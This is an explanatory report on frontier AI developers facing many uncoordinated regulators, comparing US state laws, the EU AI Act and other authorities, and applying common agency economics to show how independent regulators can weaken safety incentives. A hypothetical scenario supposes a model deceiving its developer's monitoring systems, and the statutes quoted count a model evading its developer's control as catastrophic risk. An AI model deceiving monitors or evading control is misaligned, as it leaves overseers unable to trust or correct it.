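# AI Developers Under Many Uncoordinated Regulators

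## Which regulators does a frontier AI developer answer to?

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single such model can both write software and answer medical questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known of these developers. Legislators need a measurable boundary for regulating them, and most have chosen computing power, sometimes together with revenue. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion). The heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

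No single authority regulates a frontier AI developer. In economists' terms, a regulator that wants safe AI models is a principal, the party that wants something done. The developer is its agent, the party that does the work and knows more about how to do it. The developer runs the training and sees the test results first, while the regulator relies on reports and its own investigations. When one agent has several independent principals, economists call the arrangement a common agency.

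Regulators are uncoordinated when each sets its own demands without agreeing with the others on how much reporting, auditing and punishment one company should face in total. They may still know a great deal about each other, and legislatures often copy each other's drafts.

A hypothetical company based in San Francisco has $20 billion in annual revenue and offers one model to customers worldwide. As of December 2026, its regulators include those in its home jurisdiction.

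### The American states

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier rules, describes the mostly voluntary arrangements used instead. Five developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI) have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, and a presidential order of June 2026 created a wider voluntary scheme. The federal government also has older powers it can enforce. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Congress has passed none of the bills before it, one of which closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

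California acted first. Its SB 53 became operative on 1 January 2026 (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial full-text copy). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments removed most of its differences from California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, gives its start date as 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and went further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

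New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's definitions word for word. All three laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

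A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how it identifies and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the risks of the company's internal use of the model. Before or at each release, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. The three laws differ mainly in timing, audits and administration.

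| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
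| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer qualifies, whichever is later |
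| Ownership filing and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except framework and audit |

So in December 2026 the hypothetical company is subject to only one of the three laws, and it has weeks to prepare for the other two. Illinois's incident-reporting duty has no separate start date, so it takes effect with the law in January 2027, a year before the framework duty.

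None of these laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly mandates any particular test. A large developer is liable if it publishes nothing, misses an incident report, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard that a court would hold it to, and it can lower its risk of liability by committing to less.

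Illinois's audit has the same limit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on what it finds. It sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. This is a useful check on whether the company did what it committed to do, but the auditor does not judge whether the model is safe.

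A company with one worldwide model may in practice follow a single standard. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the states' shared template as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in those states and nationwide anyway. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many global companies did with the EU's data protection law. That forecast is plausible for published documents, since one framework can serve three states, but less so for filings, fees and incident reports, which still go to separate offices on separate schedules.

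The duties in all three statutes are also "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". Each statute allows its state to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, but in California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, and in Illinois the federal standard must also include audits. None allows a report to one state to count as a report to another. California and Illinois bar their own cities and counties from regulating frontier models' catastrophic risks.

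### The European Union

The company is subject to the EU's AI Act because it has European customers. Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

Article 53 requires a provider to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have this status if its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below 10^25. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try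 to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. One way for companies to show that they comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm.

CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models and more kinds of risk and harm than the law of any American state. For instance, it covers large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which the state definitions of catastrophic risk leave out. CSIS also observes that the EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, so Illinois is stricter on that point.

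The regulators differ more in their powers. Under Articles 91 to 93, the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The three state laws give no official an express power to take a model off the market on safety grounds. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. If that company missed one incident report in each of the three states, and each was a first violation, it would owe at most $3 million in total, or 0.015% of its revenue.

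### Authorities that work under broader or older laws

Many of the regulators with authority over a frontier AI developer get their powers from laws on personal data, consumer protection, finance or medicine. These regulators were not set up with frontier models in mind, and their powers apply whether or not a model crosses a computing threshold.

| Authority | What it demands | What it can impose |
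|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (AI Act) | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | Evaluations, restriction or recall; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| National data protection authorities in the EU (General Data Protection Regulation) | A legal basis for using personal data, respect for people's rights over it, notice of risky breaches within 72 hours | Orders to stop processing; fines up to 4% of turnover or €20 million |
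| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC Act, section 5) | No unfair or deceptive practices | Investigations, lawsuits, binding orders; civil penalties mainly for breaking an order or a rule |
| State attorneys general | Compliance with state consumer protection law and, in three states, the frontier laws | Lawsuits, injunctions, penalties that vary by state |
| Financial regulators, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | Control by banks and investment firms over the systems they use | Sanctions on the financial firm and its senior managers |
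| Medicine regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration | Review, for many products, of software intended to diagnose or treat disease | Refusal of market access, recalls, court action |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (AI Basic Act) | Risk management for the largest models; a local representative for large foreign providers | Corrective orders; fines up to 30 million won |
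| Cyberspace Administration of China (Interim Measures on generative AI) | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services able to shape opinion | Orders to correct or suspend the service; blocking of foreign services |

Data protection authorities can impose the largest percentage fines in the table, at 4% of turnover, or $800 million for our company. Their concern is narrower than the AI Office's, since they act on personal data and not on weapons or cyberattacks, but they can still have many questions about a model trained on text about real people. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation in place, so a company that satisfies the AI Office can still breach data protection law.

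The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection and competition agency, is the closest the United States has to a general federal regulator of AI companies' conduct. Its power to act against deception matters most here because developers publish so many statements about their own safety practices. For a first violation of section 5 of the FTC Act, the agency can usually obtain only an order, not a fine, but the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, and in California, New York and Illinois they also sue for penalties under those states' frontier AI laws.

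Regulators of finance and medicine usually reach the developer indirectly. If a British bank uses the developer's model to handle customers' money, the Financial Conduct Authority holds the bank responsible, and in some cases a named senior manager. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a Queen Mary University of London paper that Microsoft helped to fund, argues that this arrangement puts responsibility and knowledge in different firms. The developer knows the model's limitations and common failures but not how each customer will use it, and the customer may never learn of those failures. The paper recommends keeping the regulated firm primarily responsible and extending some duties up the supply chain to developers. That change would make the developer answer directly to regulators in every regulated sector that buys its model. Medicine works somewhat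 differently, because the Food and Drug Administration looks at what the maker intends its software to do, so a general chatbot may fall outside its rules while a version that the same company markets for diagnosis can fall inside them.

Outside the United States and Europe, South Korea and China differ widely in how they regulate AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets the same 10^26-operation threshold for its safety duties as the American states. Its maximum fine is only about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to levy fines for at least the first year. China requires approval-like steps before a public launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. Our company could also stay out of that market, but it could hardly avoid California, where it has its headquarters and staff.

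### Three ways in which authorities overlap

Overlap can arise between levels of government, between countries and between subjects. Across levels, for example, the Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general could both sue a developer over the same misleading claim about its safety testing. In principle, the higher level of government can end this kind of overlap by displacing the lower level's law. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws led to legislation being rolled back or narrowed in Colorado, Utah and Texas, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, but it did not stop the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

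A developer has no higher authority to appeal to when it answers to regulators in different countries. The AI Office and South Korea's ministry can each require an assessment of the same model, and neither has to accept the other's. Regulators of different subjects can also overlap within a single country. For example, an AI medical assistant that exposes patients' records concerns both the data protection authority and the medical device regulator, for separate reasons.

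One event can require reports to several regulators at once. Suppose that in March 2027 the company finds that its model, in ordinary use and not in a test, has been deceiving the company's monitoring systems in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That meets the definition of a critical safety incident in all three states, even if nobody has been harmed. The company must notify New York's new office and the two Illinois authorities within 72 hours and California within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the incident also exposed Europeans' personal data, the company may have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours as well. Whether it must report to the AI Office is less clear, because Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences,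 such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Deception that has not yet hurt anyone could therefore require an urgent report in Illinois but none to the AI Office.

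## What is a common agency model, and what does it predict?

A common agency model is a mathematical model of one agent, such as an AI developer, facing several principals, such as regulators. Economists specify what each principal wants, what it can observe and what it can pay or charge, then work out which incentives the principals will choose and how the agent will respond.

The simpler case has one principal, such as a shop owner who can see how much a salesperson sells but not how hard they work. Sales also depend partly on luck. A commission gives the salesperson a reason to work harder, but it makes their income less predictable. If the salesperson dislikes risk, the owner must pay more on average to keep them, so the owner offers a smaller commission than would produce the ideal amount of work. Economists call this problem moral hazard. A regulator likewise cannot see how much care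 an AI developer took, and even a careful developer can be unlucky.

Some work on AI regulation assumes a single regulator. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for example, the regulator designs one set of rules for many model providers, each with private information. Common agency models instead have many regulators and one company.

### Several principals, one agent

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) sets out the general theory. In the model, several principals announce payment schemes at the same time without consulting each other. Each scheme states what the principal will pay the agent, or charge it, for every possible outcome. The agent looks at all the schemes and then either chooses an action or refuses to take part. The principals see the outcome but not the action, which affects how likely each outcome is. Bernheim and Whinston give the example of a firm taxed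 by several levels of government, each of which also tries to influence what the firm does, perhaps by encouraging it to pollute less.

The agent responds only to the sum of the schemes. If one regulator would charge a company $3 million for an incident and another would charge $1 million, the company behaves as if a single regulator charged $4 million.

Bernheim and Whinston distinguish delegated from intrinsic common agency. Delegated common agency arises when several parties voluntarily hand decisions to the same agent, as when competing manufacturers use one broker. Intrinsic common agency arises when someone already has the right to make a decision that affects others, and those others try to influence it. Examples are a firm that owes tax to both a state and the federal government, and a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a finance vice-president.

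Later work distinguishes intrinsic from delegated common agency by which offers the agent can refuse. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) illustrates the intrinsic case with a polluting utility. An environmental agency wants the utility to produce less, and a utility commission wants it to produce more. The utility must accept both agencies' terms or leave the market. In the delegated case, the agent can accept some offers and refuse others, so no principal can impose a scheme that only takes money away.

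A frontier AI developer mostly faces intrinsic common agency. It can stay out of some markets, such as mainland China, but in any market it enters, it must deal with all the regulators. A company that serves European customers cannot choose to be regulated by the AI Office but not by the data protection authorities.

### When independent principals get the right result

One of Bernheim and Whinston's two main results is that, in equilibrium, the principals' combined payments induce whatever action the agent takes as cheaply as possible. Equilibrium means that no principal gains by changing its payment scheme alone. Any principal can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with the total it prefers. Suppose two principals together expect to pay $30 million, and a better-designed total would induce the same action for $25 million. Either principal could change its own scheme to produce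 the cheaper total and keep the $5 million, so the original schemes were not in equilibrium.

The other result concerns the action itself. Suppose the principals could observe the action and agree on it, and call the result the ideal outcome at the ideal cost. Independent principals generally induce the right action only if cooperating principals could have reached that ideal even without observing the action. This is possible in three cases:

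- the agent would in any case prefer the action that the principals jointly want;
- the agent does not care which action it takes;
- the agent is risk-neutral, so it cares about its average income and not about how much that income varies.

In other cases, hidden action already causes a loss when principals cooperate, and their failure to cooperate adds to it. Bernheim and Whinston show that when the agent's action is an amount of effort, the agent exerts too little under fairly natural conditions. To get more effort from an agent that dislikes risk, the principals must make its rewards depend more steeply on the outcome and compensate it for the extra risk. In equilibrium, each of J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost.

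Independent principals can still induce the best action if the agent chooses from a short list and that action is much better for the principals than the next best one. A developer's decision on whether to release a model may be closer to this case than its decision on how much to spend on testing, which it can adjust in small steps.

Competition between principals does not by itself make the outcome inefficient. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman studied principals and an agent who all have complete information, such as interest groups lobbying a government over taxes. They proved that when each principal's offers truthfully reflect how much it values each result, the principals' independent choices lead to an efficient action. The losses in Bernheim and Whinston's model arise when separate principals cannot see the agent's action and the agent dislikes risk.

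### Dixit's linear model

Bernheim and Whinston's theory shows that effort will often be too low, but not by how much. To calculate that, economists use a simpler model with linear incentives. According to Bentz (1999), in *Essays in the Theory of Organizational Structure*, Holmström and Milgrom worked out the case of two principals in an unpublished 1988 paper. Dixit (1997), in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, extended it to any number of principals to explain why incentives inside government agencies are usually weak. Dixit's agent was a public body, with legislators, courts and the public as its principals, so applying the model to a private company under several regulators takes an extra step.

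Dixit gives a full derivation in his lecture notes, *Incentives for Effort* (2009). Put in terms of regulation, it concerns a company whose work has two results, safety and privacy. A safety regulator values only safety, at p per unit, and a privacy regulator values only privacy, also at p per unit. Both regulators can see both results. The derivation for safety follows, and privacy works the same way.

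The company chooses an amount of effort x on safety, which costs it ½kx², so the cost rises faster when k is larger. The regulators measure a safety result equal to x plus luck, which has variance v. Each regulator offers a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the result. The incentive power s is the total the company gains or loses when the result changes by one unit. Risk costs the company ½avs², where a measures how much the company dislikes risk.

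**The company's effort.** One more unit of effort brings in s and costs kx, so the company works until the two are equal:

x = s/k

**Cooperating regulators.** The company will take part only if the fixed amount covers its effort and its risk, so the regulators end up bearing both costs. Together they choose s to maximise

px − ½kx² − ½avs²

With s/k in place of x, this becomes ps/k − s²/2k − ½avs². At the maximum, a small change in s makes no difference, which requires p/k − s/k − avs = 0. The solution is

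s = p/(1 + avk)

If the company did not mind risk, a would be zero and the company would face the full value p of each unit of safety. The best incentive gets weaker as the company minds risk more, as the result gets noisier, and as effort gets more costly.

**Independent regulators.** Let r be the power that the safety regulator sets on the safety result and t the power that the privacy regulator sets on the same result, so that s = r + t. The safety regulator takes t as given. Each unit of effort is worth p to the regulator, and it also brings the company t from outside, which lets the regulator lower its own fixed amount. It therefore maximises (p + t)x − ½kx² − ½avs², which gives

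s(1 + avk) = p + t

The privacy regulator puts no value on safety, but the company's effort on safety brings in r from the safety regulator. The same reasoning gives

s(1 + avk) = r

Adding the two conditions gives 2s(1 + avk) = p + s, so

s = p/(1 + 2avk)

With n regulators, the n conditions add up to ns(1 + avk) = p + (n − 1)s, and

s = p/(1 + n·avk)

Bentz points out that the effect is the same as if the company's dislike of risk had grown n times larger.

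When p = 1 and avk = 1, cooperating regulators set an incentive power of 1/2, two independent regulators produce 1/3, and five produce 1/6. Because effort is proportional to incentive power, the company puts a third as much effort into safety under five independent regulators as under cooperating ones.

| Independent regulators | Power set by the one that values the result | Power set by each of the others | Total incentive power | Joint gain, compared with cooperation |
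|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1/2 | none | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 89% |
| 5 | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 56% |
| 10 | 10/11 | −1/11 | 1/11 | 33% |

The joint gain is the value of the result to the regulators minus the company's costs of effort and risk. It falls more slowly than effort at first, because weaker incentives also reduce those costs. With two independent regulators, effort falls by a third but the joint gain falls by only about a ninth.

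### Why each regulator works against the others

The negative numbers in the table mean that the privacy regulator pays the company when safety goes badly and charges it when safety goes well. The privacy regulator does this to sell the company insurance against the risk created by the safety regulator's incentive, not because it opposes safety. In return, the company accepts a lower fixed amount from the privacy regulator.

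At first, the two of them give up almost nothing for this insurance. The company has already chosen the effort that maximizes its profit, so a little less effort barely lowers that profit, while the reduction in risk is a real benefit. The safety regulator loses, because it valued that effort at more than it was paying for it.

The safety regulator responds by raising its own incentive from 1/2 to 2/3. This only partly offsets the insurance, because part of what it pays for good safety results now passes through the company to the privacy regulator. The same happens on privacy with the regulators' roles reversed, so the company's incentives on both safety and privacy end up too weak.

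Dixit also gives a remedy. If the privacy regulator cannot see the safety result, or the law forbids it to reward or punish the company for that result, then t must be zero. The safety regulator's condition becomes s(1 + avk) = p, and incentive power returns to p/(1 + avk), its level under cooperation. This works without any agreement between the regulators, as long as each keeps to its own subject. Dixit adds that in politics it is hard to compartmentalise information or limit principals' actions in this way.

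The remedy also assumes that effort on one result does not make effort on the other harder or easier. If the two compete for the same staff or money, separate regulators can make incentives too strong, as happens when regulators pull a company in opposite directions.

Regulators who want the same result cannot use this remedy in full. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) studies two principals who both benefit from a single task, such as two organisations funding the same medical research. Each has its own imperfect measure of the agent's effort. Suppose each principal receives half the benefit, the total benefit is 1 per unit of effort, and avk = 1 for each measure. Cooperating principals would use both measures and set a total incentive power of 2/3. Independent principals who each use only their own measure set 1/4 each, or 1/2 in total. If they share their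 measures, the total is still 1/2. Better information allows stronger incentives, but each principal also relies more on the other to motivate the agent, and in this symmetrical case the two effects cancel out.

When the principals differ, sharing information can raise or lower total welfare. Maier and Ottaviani find that it always raises welfare if the less informed principal cares more about the result. It lowers welfare if the less informed principal cares somewhat less than the other. If that principal cares much less, sharing raises welfare again, because without sharing the principal would hardly use its information.

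Bernheim and Whinston propose two other remedies. A further party could pay the principals according to results, which works only if the rules keep that party from dealing directly with the agent. Alternatively, the principals could deal only with an intermediary, who alone sets the agent's incentives, but then the rules must keep the principals from dealing directly with the agent. A regulatory version of the second remedy would let one body handle the developer and bar the other authorities from acting against it separately. *Incentives in Common Agency* describes another remedy that uses contingent monitoring. It needs no such ban but depends on the agent's risk aversion falling quickly enough as the agent gets richer.

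### How well the model fits regulation

Regulators mostly fine companies rather than pay them. This alone doesn't stop the model from applying, because a company's effort depends only on how much its payoff changes with the result. A fine that grows by $1 million for each unit of harm gives the same incentive as a bonus that shrinks by $1 million per unit.

The dilution in Dixit's model disappears if regulators care about different results and can only punish failure. In his model, the privacy regulator rewards the company for poor safety, which no data protection authority does. If each regulator's incentive on every result must instead be zero or positive, the privacy regulator, which would prefer a negative incentive on safety, sets zero. The safety regulator sets p/(1 + avk), exactly as under cooperation. The restriction therefore has the same effect as Dixit's remedy.

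Incentives are still diluted when the regulators care about the same result and observe the same measure of it. If n regulators each hold an equal share p/n of the benefit, Dixit's conditions again give a total incentive of p/(1 + n·avk), and each regulator's own incentive is positive. With five regulators, p = 1 and avk = 1, each sets an incentive of 1/30, for a total of 1/6. The model therefore fits the three American states, which share a definition of catastrophic risk, better than it fits the AI Office and a data protection authority.

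The model also assumes that each principal bears the cost of the incentives it sets, because it has to compensate the agent for risk and effort or the agent will leave. A regulator pays the company nothing and bears those costs only indirectly, for instance if the company withdraws a product that the public wanted or moves jobs elsewhere. The hypothetical San Francisco company cannot easily threaten to leave California, so that state's regulators have less reason to hold back than a principal in the model. If they ignore the company's costs altogether, the separate penalties may add up to too much.

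The company's attitude to risk matters most. If the company is risk-neutral (a = 0), the formula gives p for any number of regulators, and independent regulators do as well as cooperating ones. A large company owned by many shareholders should be nearly risk-neutral about small fines. The $3 million our company could owe for three missed incident reports probably doesn't worry its managers. A European fine of $600 million might, since managers can lose their jobs over it even when shareholders can absorb the loss.

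Noise and dislike of risk have the same weight in the formula. The figures below are for p = 1 and compare cooperating regulators with five independent ones.

| avk | Cooperating regulators | Five independent regulators | Independent as a share of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 22% |

Luck plays almost no part in whether a company files a report within 72 hours, so v is close to zero and having several regulators should only slightly weaken the incentive to file on time. Whether a model contributes to a catastrophe depends heavily on luck, since a careless developer may never have one and a careful developer may have one because a customer misused its model. Dixit's dilution is therefore a small concern for the current state laws, whose duties mostly involve documents and reports, but potentially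 a large one for liability for harm. The formula cannot reliably estimate the size of the effect on liability, however, because a single variance describes very rare events poorly.

Dilution can return even for a company that does not mind risk, if there is a limit on how much it can lose. Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022), in *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, studied a risk-neutral agent whose principals know only some of the actions it could take and who judge each contract by its worst possible result. They compared three rules on losses:

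- With no limit on what the agent can lose, each principal in effect sells its project to the agent for a fixed price. The agent then bears the full consequences of what it does, and the outcome is efficient.
- With a limit on the agent's total losses, independent principals leave the agent a smaller share of the results than cooperating ones would, so its incentives are weaker.
- With a separate limit for each principal, independent principals leave the agent a larger share than cooperating ones would. A principal that wants a bigger share for itself now has to pay the agent a larger fixed fee.

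An AI developer is closest to the second case. A catastrophe could cause far more damage than the company could pay for, and its regulators and victims would all be claiming against the same assets. European fines depend on worldwide turnover, so they can exceed what the company earns in Europe. Such a company could be indifferent to ordinary fines and still have weak incentives to prevent the worst accidents, and adding regulators would not necessarily strengthen those incentives.

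Assuming linear incentives is another simplification. Maier and Ottaviani note that if one principal uses a linear scheme, the other's best reply is also linear, but there may be other equilibria in which neither scheme is linear. Without assuming linearity, Marku and colleagues found that a form of linear sharing is always among a principal's best replies, and they proved that an equilibrium exists. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) assumes that principals know only the average result of each action. In that setting, it is still unknown whether an equilibrium exists in which all principals use linear contracts. Real fines are rarely linear, since most laws set a maximum.

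A developer may also know things that its regulators do not, such as how much it would cost to make a model safer. It can then earn extra profit by claiming that its costs are high. In the model by Martimort and colleagues, each regulator tries to limit that profit and ignores the distortion this causes for the others. In the most commonly studied equilibrium, the result is the same as if a single regulator cared n times as much about limiting the profit. Dixit's formula has the same n-fold effect, although risk plays no part here. In the equilibrium that the regulators prefer, they can set a minimum level of output and heavily punish anything lower, which keeps them from limiting the company's profit too aggressively. The nearest equivalent in AI regulation would be a shared minimum safety standard, which the three American state laws do not have.

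Hidden information can also reverse the prediction. *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010) models a company that must carry out two projects under mandatory regulation. Only the company knows how efficient it is, and effort on one project makes effort on the other more costly. If each project has its own regulator, the regulators compete for the company's attention. Carrasco shows that the company then cuts costs further on both projects than it would under a single regulator. It also keeps more of the benefit of becoming efficient, so it invests more in its abilities beforehand.

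## When do several regulators leave a developer with weak incentives?

A fine gives a developer a reason to be careful only if some regulator is likely to find out what it did. Dixit's model, in which independent regulators partly cancel out each other's incentives, assumes that every regulator sees the results. In practice, seeing them takes money and skilled staff, and each regulator may hope that another will provide both. Regulators may also deliberately weaken incentives by asking less of a developer that could move its business elsewhere.

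### Free-riding on oversight

Regulators free-ride when each leaves a costly task, such as an investigation, to another regulator that would also benefit from it. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two congressional committees that oversee one government agency. With some changes, the model also applies to several regulators of one firm.

Both committees want the project done cheaply. Only the agency knows how difficult the project is, so it can blame high costs on difficulty when it has made little effort. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the truth, and any findings leak to the other committee.

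Suppose that an audit of a developer's safety testing costs 10 and always reveals the truth, which is worth 8 to each of two regulators. Neither buys the audit, even though it would be worth 16 to them together. If the truth were worth only 4 to each, they would be right to skip the audit. If it were worth 12 to each, one regulator would buy the audit and the other would read the findings for free. The regulators fail to buy a worthwhile audit only when it costs more than it is worth to any one of them but less than it is worth to all of them together. If the truth is worth 8 to each, that means a cost between 8 and 16 with two regulators, or between 8 and 40 with five.

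Keeping audit findings secret would not help. Two regulators that each valued the findings at 12 would both pay for the same audit, and if each valued them at 8, still neither would buy it.

Until an audit reveals the truth, the principals in Gailmard's model also face the n-fold distortion that Martimort and colleagues found, and the agent makes too little effort. A successful audit lets independent principals get the ideal effort from the agent.

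Better audits do not reliably solve the problem. Gailmard proved that as audits become more reliable, principals (here, the regulators) buy too few of them over a wider range of costs. Each improvement also benefits the other principal, and whoever pays for the audit ignores that benefit. An improvement can even leave the principals worse off. Suppose that the truth is worth 50 to each of two regulators, and that an audit costs 10 and succeeds 70% of the time. If one regulator audits, a second audit raises the chance of learning the truth from 70% to 91%, which is worth 10.5 to the regulator that pays for it. Both regulators audit, and their joint gain is 71 after costs. If audits instead succeed 80% of the time, a second audit is worth only 8, so only one regulator audits and the joint gain falls to 70.

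Now suppose a new method succeeds 75% of the time. A second audit would add less than 19 percentage points, worth about 9.4, so one regulator stops auditing. The chance of learning the truth drops from 91% to 75%, and the joint gain drops to 65. A much better method, with a 90% success rate, would still be an improvement because one audit alone would give a joint gain of 80.

A regulator may also gain something from an audit that it does not have to share, such as publicity. If an elected attorney general values the headlines at 3, the first audit is worth 11 to that office, so it will pay the audit's cost of 10. This may be one reason regulators open investigations that others could open instead. A legislature can also make the company pay, as Illinois does with its yearly audit. No regulator then bears the cost, but the company may gain influence over the auditor.

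### Competition in leniency

A company that can choose its regulator may pick the one that requires the least, and regulators that want its business may respond by requiring less. This can happen only if the company can move, the regulator gains from hosting it, and part of the harm falls elsewhere.

Suppose that two states compete for an AI laboratory that brings 6 in taxes and jobs. If their rules are equally strict, each state gets half the laboratory, worth 3. Lenient rules cause an expected harm of 10, spread evenly over five states. If one state becomes lenient, it attracts the whole laboratory and gains 6 − 2 = 4. The other state gets nothing and still suffers a harm of 2, so it becomes lenient as well. The laboratory splits again, and each state ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 3 it had when both were strict. The three other states lose 2 each.

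If any of the conditions fails, a state has no reason to start loosening its rules. The table shows what one state gains by loosening them while its rival stays strict.

| | State stays strict | State becomes lenient |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 3 | 4 |
| The laboratory cannot move | 3 | 1 |
| Hosting the laboratory is worth nothing | 0 | −2 |
| All the harm falls on the host state | 3 | −4 |

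For a frontier developer, two of the conditions clearly hold. Governments want the jobs, tax revenue and prestige that AI companies bring, and a catastrophe caused by a model could hurt people anywhere. The first condition mostly fails, because the main AI laws depend on where a company sells its model and not only on where its offices are. If our San Francisco company moved to Texas, it would have the same obligations to the EU's AI Office, and New York's law would still cover any models it deployed there.

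A company can instead threaten to delay or withhold a product. This may work on a small country, but the threat is less credible in California or the EU. Governments may also soften their rules to help their own developers compete with foreign ones, even if no developer would move.

The developer can still choose its regulator where the rules depend on location. For example, its choice of European headquarters can determine which national authority leads on data protection. It might also be able to choose among regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision before launch. The AI Act requires EU member states to set up sandboxes for AI, and Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that companies could shop around among them if national approaches differ. One of the member states' aims for their sandboxes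 is to attract AI businesses.

This forecast concerns schemes that most states were still preparing. Developers also have limited incentive to shop around, because a sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules and taking part does not create a presumption that a product complies. The sandboxes mainly serve makers of high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office enforces the Act for general-purpose models across the EU, so a frontier developer cannot choose a more lenient member state.

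### When weak rules let the developer do less

Companies can free-ride too. A frontier developer often sells its model to firms that adapt it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapting firm, or both.

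In the simplest version of the model, the developer first raises the product's safety from zero to some level, and the adapting firm can then raise it further. A firm that adds x units of safety pays x². Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, which we can assume the two firms split equally. Each firm therefore earns ½ per unit and stops adding safety when its marginal cost, 2x, reaches ½. Each firm adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5.

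Suppose a regulator requires the adapting firm to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, when the product already reaches 0.5 without the rule. The developer now knows that the adapting firm must reach 0.4 or leave the market, so the developer adds no safety. The adapting firm adds all of it, because a small profit is better than none. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

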